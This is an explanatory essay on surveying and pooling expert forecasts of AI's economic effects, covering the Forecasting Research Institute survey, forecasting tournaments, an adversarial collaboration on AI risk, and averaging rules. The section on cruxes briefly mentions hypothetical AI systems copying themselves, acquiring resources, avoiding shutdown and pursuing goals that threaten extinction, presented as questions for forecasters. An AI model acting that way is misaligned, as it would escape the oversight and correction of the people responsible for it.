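The 121 experts are 69 economists and 52 people the institute calls AI experts. Of those 52, 27 work in the AI industry and 25 are policy researchers, mostly at think tanks, so nearly half of the "AI experts" may not be AI specialists.

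Only 3% of the economists invited responded, so the sample could easily be unrepresentative. The institute invited every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics and many other prominent economists, but only two people from that group are in the results. The economists who answered were younger and less experienced than those invited. Just 35% were from North America, although the questions were about the American economy. When the institute gave extra weight to economists from under-represented continents and levels of experience, the main results barely changed. This weighting can't correct for differences in opinion about AI, because nobody knows what the economists who didn't respond think.

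The AI industry sample is even more doubtful. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part in the survey points out that the institute listed 2,209 people in the industry, counting some more than once, and that only 30 completed the survey. He suspects that the employees willing to take time off work were those who expected AI to have the least impact. The institute paid experts $100 an hour for up to ten hours, which probably did little to attract well-paid engineers who thought the next few years were decisive. But people who expect AI to transform the economy have a strong reason to put their forecasts on record, so the bias could be in either direction.

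### What the groups expect

The groups gave very similar probabilities to the three scenarios. The figures below are averages.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Economists gave rapid progress a probability only 2 percentage points lower than AI experts did. Forecasts differed much more within each group. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

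The median forecasts of annual GDP growth are also close together, except in the rapid scenario in the 2040s.

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

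The economists in the survey forecast higher growth than most official forecasters, who expect it to slow. For 2045–2049, the two long-range forecasts that the institute found are 1.3% and 1.6% a year, about a percentage point below the economists' forecast. Because the economists' forecast is close to the 2.4% a year that growth averaged from 2021 to 2025, they seem to expect AI to make great progress but hardly change the economy. However, they also expect TFP growth to rise from about 1% a year now to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. If AI accounts for the whole increase, the median economist expects three to eight times as much from AI as Acemoglu does.

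In the rapid scenario, AI experts expect bigger changes than economists in most respects. The table gives median forecasts for 2050.

| Outcome | Recent level | Economists, rapid | AI experts, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment rate | – | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
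| Wealth owned by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 80% | 80% |

AI experts expect faster growth than economists do, but a smaller rise in the typical household's income. Their two forecasts are compatible if more of the gains go to people who own the machines. Even so, their median forecast for unemployment is below the 10–20% that Amodei thinks possible within a few years.

The Forecasting Research Institute says that in the survey's rapid scenario, AI would cause about half of the fall in labour-force participation, or 10 million lost jobs. It compared economists' forecasts of participation in 2050 under slow progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55.0%). The difference of 4.2 percentage points, applied to about 270 million adults, is 11 million, which the institute rounded down. By this calculation, AI's share of the fall is 60% rather than half. More importantly, the estimate applies only if progress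 is rapid, which economists gave a 14% chance, so it would be a misquotation to write that "economists expect AI to destroy 10 million jobs". The institute also warns that the two scenarios could differ in ways other than AI.

Asking about policy separately from growth and jobs showed that the economists and the public disagreed about policy even though their forecasts were fairly similar. Among the public, 57% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with only 14% of the economists. The economists opposed it even though they expected it to raise labour-force participation by a percentage point by 2030, more than any of the other five policies in the survey. Better forecasts would probably not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about costs and values.

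### Why capable AI might change growth so little

The economists' most common explanation was that firms take a long time to adopt new technology. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also expected ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to cancel out some of the gains. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, or the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that any rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has.

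Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh such obstacles. Some thought that GDP would stop being a useful measure, or that the United States might no longer exist.

Bayesian Investor, one of the high forecasters, gave rapid progress a 49% chance in a similar survey in February 2026 and forecast average growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. He argues that population growth raises GDP, and that human-level AI would be like a very fast increase in population. Growth would then depend on how quickly factories could build robots. He also thinks that studies of how firms adopted earlier technologies will be a poor guide if AI can run new companies almost by itself, because those companies could replace the slow adopters.

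If he is right about the new companies, "how much will the economy grow if AI progress is rapid?" is still a hybrid question. The scenario specifies what AI can do, but how fast firms will adopt it depends partly on whether AI can help them adopt it, which an economist can't learn from the history of electric motors.

The institute concedes that its survey may have biased the forecasts towards historical values. Respondents saw historical data prominently displayed beside each question, and a person who has just looked at forty years of growth between 0% and 5% may hesitate to forecast 15%. The charts would also have helped respondents who didn't know what normal growth was. An organiser could find out which effect is stronger by showing the charts to a random half of the respondents.

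### A probability is not a share of votes

LEAP's panellists predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel will call AI progress rapid in December 2030. This figure is a predicted share of panellists, not a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Two panellists could both answer 25% for different reasons. One is certain that AI will end up near the upper edge of the moderate scenario, where a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. She gives almost no chance to a world that most experts would call rapid. The other thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will be so advanced that everyone on the panel calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Treating both answers as the probability of the rapid scenario would badly misrepresent the first panellist's view.

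This problem mostly doesn't affect the March 2026 survey. It also mentioned a panel, but asked for the probability that the experts on it would judge each scenario to be the best overall match. The first panellist would answer about 0% and the second 25%, as they should. The economists' 14% is therefore a probability, though of a panel's verdict, and a panel could misjudge how far AI has come. Comparing LEAP's 23% with this survey's 14% doesn't show that one group is more optimistic about AI, because the two surveys asked different questions.

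### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham, who compiled the tally of published growth forecasts, has argued that the dispute is "about the AI, not about the economics". In the passage the Forecasting Research Institute quotes, he says forecasters mainly disagree about how fast AI's capabilities will improve. He thinks they disagree less about how quickly firms will adopt AI or how well it can replace human services.

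Cunningham thinks most forecasters are like Anna and Ben in the earlier example, but the institute concluded from the variance of the forecasts that they are more like Carla and David. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean.

The calculation repeats three steps many times. It picks an economist at random, uses her scenario probabilities to pick a scenario, and draws a growth rate from the range she considers plausible in that scenario. The resulting growth rates vary for four reasons. The institute found that these contribute as follows to the variation in growth for 2025–2029.

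| Why the growth rates vary | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

About 84% of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The remaining 16.4% comes from disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about what happens to growth within a scenario. That disagreement has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points of growth, compared with less than 0.1 for their disagreement about scenarios.

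Disagreement within scenarios also accounted for much more of the variance than disagreement about scenario probabilities for employment, income and inequality, and among the other groups. For labour-force participation in 2050, the shares were 39.7% and 0.2% among economists, and 61.7% and 0.7% among AI experts.

The tables of medians alone support the institute's view. Economists and AI experts give rapid progress almost the same probability, but in that scenario economists forecast 3.5% growth for 2045–2049 and AI experts forecast 5.3%. Differences in the probabilities they give can't explain this gap, because both groups are assuming rapid progress.

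A comparison with LEAP supports the same conclusion. In February 2026, the institute gave that panel a shorter version of the survey. Although the panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, the median unconditional growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5% in both. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two surveys.

### How much the calculation can show

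Disagreement about AI contributes so little partly because these economists think rapid progress would do little to growth by 2030. The variance it produces is

(difference in average growth between scenarios)² × (variance of the probabilities given to rapid progress)

The published shares imply that average growth is only about 1 percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two combined. If one economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and another gives it 7%, roughly the edges of the middle half of the group, and they agree about everything else, their growth forecasts will differ by just 0.13 points. If they both believed that rapid progress would bring Korinek and Suh's 18% growth instead of 2.5%, the same disagreement about AI would put their forecasts 2 points apart.

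If disagreement about effects stayed the same, disagreement about AI progress would become the larger of the two once economists thought that rapid progress added about 7 points to growth. The 0.3% is small because most economists don't think AI progress matters much for growth by 2030, even though they disagree quite a lot about how fast it will be. People who think it matters enormously would have good reason to focus on that disagreement.

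The scenarios are also coarse. Respondents gave ranges only for rapid progress and for their unconditional forecast, so the institute had to combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario. When two economists disagreed about whether progress would be slow or moderate, the calculation counted it as disagreement about the economy. Economists disagreed about AI most on this question, but that disagreement can't explain much of the 16.1%. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. An economist who gave slow progress a 60% probability would therefore forecast growth only about a quarter of a percentage point lower than one who gave it 17%.

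A similar problem arises within the rapid scenario. Different respondents might imagine anything from AI that barely fits the description to AI that far exceeds it. The institute acknowledges that this could make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. But it says that respondents' written explanations show few extreme differences, and that those who departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

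That is a reasonable defence of the results for 2030 but not of those for 2050, because all three scenarios stop in 2030. An economist who forecasts growth in the late 2040s has to imagine another fifteen years of AI progress, and the survey had no question about what she imagined. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress before 2030 was moderate or rapid, so the choice of scenario barely affected his forecast for 2050. The calculation would treat his disagreement with others as economic, though much of it is about AI after 2030. This may be partly why the share of variance from disagreement within scenarios rises so much in the later forecasts, for example from 11.6% to 39.7% for economists' forecasts of labour-force participation. The AI experts' 5.3% for the late 2040s is ambiguous in the same way. They may have a different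 view of how economies respond to AI, or they may be imagining much better AI.

To prevent a few extreme answers from dominating, the institute capped the tails of the growth forecasts at 10% a year, so a forecast of 32% would have counted as 10%. About a quarter of the AI experts gave 10% or more as their central forecast for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, so the cap affected more than a few outliers. It makes disagreement about effects look smaller than it is, but it also narrows the gap between scenarios, which makes disagreement about AI matter less. The cap's overall effect on the comparison is therefore unclear.

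The institute also removed answers that contradicted each other. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and her range for growth in that scenario has a variance of 4. That scenario alone adds at least 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the variance of her unconditional forecast. If the range she gave for that forecast has a variance of only 1, no answer for the other scenarios can make her figures consistent. People are more likely to make this mistake if they give rapid progress a high probability, so removing these answers may have made economists look more united about AI than they were. The paper's text gives the share of economists' answers that were incoherent as 11% to 21%, depending on the question, but its table of removed answers gives 6% to 16%. For growth by 2030 the table gives 7%, which is probably too few to overturn a ratio of more than 50 to 1.

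### Typical forecasters and famous ones

The institute and Cunningham were also studying different people. The institute surveyed economists and AI experts, and three-quarters of its economists gave unconditional forecasts of 3% growth or less for 2025–2029. Cunningham was trying to explain published forecasts. People often published these because they had something striking to say, and almost nobody in the middle of the survey's range has written a paper predicting growth of about 2.5%.

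Cunningham's explanation fits some of the published forecasts well. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume that machines will be able to do all tasks within twenty. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that sceptics like Acemoglu and optimists like Korinek largely agree on the economic mechanisms but make very different assumptions about AI.

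A faster or slower path for AI can't explain the gap between Epoch's model and the economists' forecasts. According to the summary in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the model's growth rates may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. The economists in the survey imagined AI that surpasses people at most tasks, far more than 30%, yet forecast 3.3% growth over the rest of this decade and 3.5% in the late 2040s. Either the obstacles to using AI are greater than the model assumes, or overcoming them would raise growth more than the economists expect.

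Cunningham's claim therefore explains well why Acemoglu and Korinek disagree, but the institute's better explains why ordinary economists do. An organiser can find out which kind of disagreement she is dealing with by asking each forecaster to work from the other's assumptions. If Acemoglu also arrived at growth of about 18% when told to assume that machines will be able to do all work within twenty years, he and Korinek would disagree only about AI.

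## Letting the fields argue with each other

Asking Acemoglu to forecast using Korinek's assumptions about AI would show where the two economists disagree, but it wouldn't give either of them new evidence. For that, forecasters need to hear each other's reasons. An economist can tell an AI specialist how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies and learn in return which test scores to distrust, which should improve both their forecasts.

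Discussion can also make forecasts worse. People drift towards the first number someone mentions, or towards the majority, because it is uncomfortable to be the only one who disagrees. They also defer to people with a good reputation, and so tend to repeat those people's errors. Reputation was a poor guide to accuracy at Burgman and colleagues' workshops.

Agreement is misleading when experts reach it by deferring to a prominent colleague. If economists forecast 2% growth only because a Nobel laureate did, their forecasts add nothing to her evidence. Someone who sees only the final forecasts can't tell whether this has happened, so an organiser should collect each expert's forecast privately before the discussion starts.

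### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange reasons without the pressures of a meeting. The usual version has four steps:

1. Each expert answers the question privately and gives reasons.
2. The organiser sends everyone the median, the spread of the answers and the reasons, without names.
3. Each expert answers again, and those who are still far from the median explain why.
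4. The organiser repeats the exchange until the answers stop changing much, then takes the median of the last round.

Because the arguments are anonymous, a laureate has to persuade the panel without relying on her reputation. But seeing the panel's median can still push experts to conform. An expert who moves towards it only because she feels exposed makes the panel look more certain without making it more accurate. The organiser can look for this by asking everyone who moved which reason changed their mind.

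The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) allows more conversation. Participants first research the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, and say how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. They then see one another's answers without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and what the question means, without requiring agreement. Each person then privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser averages these.

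There is some evidence that the second round helps. The study of 76 people in which titles and age made no clear difference to accuracy tested this protocol with questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Discussion improved the estimates of both individuals and groups, partly because it exposed differences in how people had read the questions. Exposing those differences should also help with questions about AI, where a phrase such as "most office work" can mean very different things to an economist and an engineer. The other benefits of discussion may not carry over, because people forecasting a reef's condition a few months ahead can point each other to measurements, while nobody has measurements of an economy in which machines do most work.

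### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried structured argument on questions about a much more distant future. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, according to Williams's write-up of some of the results. The public call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, advertised questions about AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war over periods from less than three years to more than thirty.

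Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later moved into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and reasons. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and every team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments.

The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, but not on questions about 2100. For those, they rewarded superforecasters and experts for predicting each other's answers. A superforecaster did well if her guess was close to the experts' median, even if she disagreed with it. The organisers reasoned that predicting the other group's answers required understanding its best arguments. They also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

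Rewarding people for predicting others' opinions is a clever way to make them listen, but it doesn't require them to understand those opinions or change their own minds. A superforecaster who correctly predicts that the experts will be stubborn earns the same reward as one who understands why they believe what they do.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was designed in the hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to agree on good answers. They still disagreed in most categories of risk, and the gap was widest for AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few minds had changed, even among the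 most active participants.

### Who gave the 25%?

One of the tournament's questions was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster put the probability at 5% at the start and 2.5% at the end, while the median AI expert put it at 25% both times, so months of discussion had apparently widened the gap.

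The essay calls all 80 experts "AI experts", but many of them specialised in nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The tournament didn't recruit economists as a group, so the essay's argument has to use the superforecasters in their place. The 25% also came from very few AI experts; Hadshar, who analysed the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, lists five.

Hadshar also reports a survey that many participants filled in between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament had ended. It repeated the growth question and added one on the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as growth above 15% in a single year. The table gives median answers, with the number of people in brackets. The tournament column covers only those who later took the survey.

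| Group | Tournament, by 2100 | Survey, by 2100 | Survey, "transformative AI" by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 25% (5) | 5% (23) | 15% (23) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) | 16% (58) |
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) | 3.8% (78) |

With 23 AI experts instead of five, the gap shrinks from about 22 percentage points to two. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can hardly explain this, since it should have raised people's forecasts of growth. More likely, the five who had answered the growth question in the tournament were unusual, perhaps because people who expect explosive growth find the question more interesting. But the survey respondents weren't paid for accuracy and didn't discuss their answers, so the 5% may reflect careless guesses.

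The last column suggests that it is. If growth exceeds 15% by 2070, it has also exceeded 15% by 2100, so no consistent person can give the earlier date a higher probability. But the AI experts' median probability was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. Some of them were probably responding to the words "transformative AI" rather than the definition. An organiser who quotes the 25%, the 15% or the 5% as what AI experts believe about growth is relying heavily on a handful of people or on the wording of the question.

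Differences in knowledge of AI don't simply explain the forecasts of experts in other fields either. The median probability of transformed growth, from AI or any other cause, was 5% among the AI experts and 10% among all experts, so the experts on nuclear weapons, biology and general risks must have had a median of at least 10%. They knew less about AI than the AI experts did but thought transformed growth was more likely.

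### Which group was closer?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups on four of these questions about AI progress. The MATH benchmark consists of competition mathematics, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

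| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The AI experts were closer than the superforecasters every time, and on average they gave the real outcomes two and a half times as much probability, but they were still badly surprised. If we treat the four as yes-or-no questions, the AI experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. Before the tournament ended, the experts' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035.

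Specialists also expected more from climate technology than superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the climate experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million by superforecasters and 0.60 million by the experts. One explanation for both the AI and climate results is that specialists tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, which happened to make their 2022 forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen.

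The groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Neither superforecasters nor experts individually beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe, but it found almost no relation between the two. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ consistently in their views about the risks up to 2100. This result is based on only 38 questions. More will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and AI experts 9%.

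The AI experts' better record on test scores is some reason to prefer their forecasts of capability, but a much weaker reason to prefer their forecasts of growth.

### Eight weeks of argument about one question

Critics of the tournament suspected that participants, who had dozens of topics to cover, had never really engaged with each other. So the institute tried again with fewer people and a single disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

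The organisers recruited 22 people to consider, in April and May 2023, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The organisers expected the eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers familiar with AI, to give more than 10%.

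The sceptics first read essays arguing that AI was an enormous risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent. They summarised each other's positions, then looked for *cruxes*, which were questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change someone's forecast for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

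At the start, the median sceptic gave existential catastrophe a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said that governments and the public had taken the newly released GPT-4 more seriously than expected. One had halved a 60% forecast, partly for that reason.

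### Looking for something both sides would accept

The cruxes are the most useful part of the project for growth forecasters. Suppose an economist gives a 10% chance that US growth will exceed 5% in some year before 2040, and an AI specialist gives 40%. One possible crux is whether, by 2029, AI will run the accounts of a thousand firms without human help.

| | Chance that it happens | Chance of fast growth if it does | Chance of fast growth if it doesn't | Overall chance of fast growth |
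|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| AI specialist | 60% | 50% | 25% | 40% |

Today they are 30 percentage points apart. That gap will shrink by a third, to 20 points, whether or not AI runs the accounts by 2029. They will be at 30% and 50% if it does, and at 5% and 25% if it doesn't.

Rosenberg and colleagues found no question nearly this good. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would on average reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or about 5%.

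This is partly because a forecaster's expected future probability has to equal her present one. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that she will one day raise it to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. A confident sceptic must therefore expect even a good crux to leave her forecast roughly unchanged.

The groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants would have learned most from progress in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or AI that had tried to gain power. Evidence that persuaded one group would often not have persuaded the other. The short-term economic effects of AI, though much discussed in public, were a weak crux for both. One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. This could mean that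 people follow their friends, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people trust their friends to notice new evidence.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. One sceptic wrote that they thought a 1% risk was high "for us".

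This resembles the dispute among growth forecasters, many of whom expect very capable AI but disagree about how quickly it will change anything. The two groups in the collaboration also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. Rosenberg and colleagues found that such disagreements were often connected to more general beliefs about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

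### Why did nobody persuade anybody?

The collaboration tested whether poor engagement explained the disagreement, and the results count moderately against that explanation. By the end, each group could list the other's main arguments much as that group did itself. The critics' case for poor engagement is stronger for the tournament. Peter McCluskey, a participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, had forgotten that smart people thought AI was mostly hype, and wrote that he "was unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped".

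Engagement may still have been one-sided. The sceptics had assigned reading and guest speakers from the other camp, but the concerned group seems to have had no matching course on, say, how slowly past technologies spread. An organiser bringing together economists and AI specialists should give both groups homework and have each side summarise the other's case until the other side accepts the summary. This is worth a few hours because it reveals misunderstandings, but the collaboration gives little reason to spend another seventy.

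The choice of participants probably mattered too. The collaboration's organisers sought people with widely separated forecasts, either below 1% or above 10%, and less certain people might have changed their forecasts more. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of the concerned participants, which may have brought in people whose careers depended on the risk being serious. In the tournament, the growth result depends on five people. These results don't show that ordinary economists and AI specialists would fail to persuade each other, and the survey of March 2026 found that the two groups disagreed much less to begin with. An organiser who wants to know whether discussion helps should also invite people whose forecasts fall between the extremes, and should report how many people each median is based on.

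Asterisk's essay offers a different explanation. Its author, who was the sceptic in the magazine's earlier debate about explosive growth, thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. He cites a 2026 paper in which the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy where AI does more and more tasks, including research. Under some assumptions growth passes 20% and keeps accelerating, and under others it continues much as before. A reader who already expects one of these outcomes has little reason to switch. He thinks people's forecasts come mainly from starting beliefs, formed over a lifetime from evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI.

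He admits this is close to circular, since an argument that persuades nobody is weak by definition. Probability theory makes the idea more precise. Evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false doubles a forecaster's odds for the claim, as it did for Goldman's novice. The table applies this rule to the two starting points in the tournament's growth question.

| | Starting probability | After evidence twice as likely if true | After evidence 100 times as likely if true |
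|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 25% | 40% | 97% |
| Superforecaster | 5% | 10% | 84% |

Weak evidence moves both people in the same direction but leaves them further apart in percentage points, even though neither has made a mistake. Only very strong evidence brings them close together.

But weak evidence can't be the whole explanation. When the superforecasters went from 5% to 2.75%, they treated the discussion as evidence that was about half as likely if explosive growth was coming as if it wasn't. AI experts who read that evidence the same way would have dropped from 25% to about 15%, but they stayed at 25%. Either the two groups interpreted the same arguments differently, or five people are too few to reveal a shift.

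If starting beliefs are the main obstacle, an organiser can at least make forecasters state them. Before discussing AI, each forecaster could name the past episode she thinks is the best comparison, such as computers, the industrial revolution or a sudden rise in population, and say what growth she would expect from that alone. Readers could then see how much of a forecast comes from the comparison and how much from evidence about AI, which they need to know before averaging the forecasts.

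The institute's own researchers blame the lack of feedback. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that careful reasoners should have been able to persuade each other at least somewhat, but that people look for confirmation of their existing beliefs when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

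The first observation is ambiguous, because someone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous after 2030 should make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is better evidence of careless thinking, because the tournament paid people to predict other participants' answers correctly. It also suggests that people can recite an opponent's arguments without knowing how opponents weigh them.

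Feedback doesn't change everyone's mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that both theories had become more precise. Still, the people who shifted their views in the 2023 collaboration did so mostly because of news events rather than arguments, which fits both this explanation and Asterisk's.

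The remedy is for forecasters to agree in advance on a near-term test of their disagreement. Acemoglu and Korinek, for example, could each write down what they would conclude by 2030 if wage gaps between occupations shrank as AI spread, and what they would conclude if the gaps stayed the same. The wording needs care. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that if the question is whether an AI will "resist being shut down", a worried person imagines it defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a program that meets the definition on a technicality. Both can claim that the result supports them. Forecasters who can't think of any observation before 2030 that would change their forecasts by more than a percentage point or two would gain little from another meeting.

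## Pooling several people's answers to the same question

A panel can discuss a question for months and still disagree, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did, but someone planning a budget needs one number. If everyone answered the same question, the organiser can pool the answers, and the average of several forecasts is often more accurate than any one person's. But there are several kinds of average, and when the panel's specialists come from different fields, even a sensible kind can produce a number that nobody who knew all the evidence would accept.

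### Four rules applied to one panel

Suppose five forecasters estimate the chance that US growth will exceed 5% in some year before 2040. They answer 1%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%.

The *median* is the middle answer, 20%. The *linear average* adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = 24.2%

For the *average of log-odds*, the organiser first converts each probability into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25. She takes the natural logarithms of the odds, averages them, and converts the result back into a probability:

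L = (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

pooled probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) = 15.1%

*Extremizing* is an adjustment she can make to any of these results. It pushes a probability away from 50%, using a number a that is greater than 1:

extremized p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. With a = 2, 15.1% becomes 3.1%.

The last column of the table gives the results if the most sceptical forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%.

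| Rule | Original answers | With 0.1% in place of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Linear average | 24.2% | 24.0% |
| Average of log-odds | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Average of log-odds, extremized with a = 2 | 3.1% | 1.2% |

The median is a good choice when some answers may be typing errors or wild guesses, but it also ignores an outlier who knows something. The linear average suits an organiser who thinks one of the five has the right probability but doesn't know which. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is the average of their probabilities, 24.2%.

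Averaging log-odds gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. The odds at 0.1% are about a tenth of the odds at 1%, so one person answering 0.1% instead of 1% can noticeably lower the pooled answer. This is reasonable if that person has strong evidence, but can distort the result if they just tend to give low numbers. A single answer of 0% would make the pooled answer 0% whatever the others said, so organisers usually replace 0% and 100% with something like 1% and 99%.

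### Why averages are often too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate from all the available evidence is 90%, an error can raise someone's answer by at most 10 points but can lower it by up to 90, so errors pull the mean down but have little effect on the median.

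The other reason is that a sensible forecaster who knows she has seen only part of the evidence will move her answer towards 50%. If five people all say 60% and each has different evidence, someone who had all of it could be much more confident. This caution affects the median and the average of log-odds too.

Baron and colleagues tested extremizing on forecasts by 1,973 people in the first year of a tournament about world events. For each of 80 questions with two possible answers, they grouped the forecasters by how they had rated their own expertise on that question. They then looked for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score.

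| Self-rated expertise | Pooling rule | Best a | Brier score before extremizing | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Linear average | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower | Linear average | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

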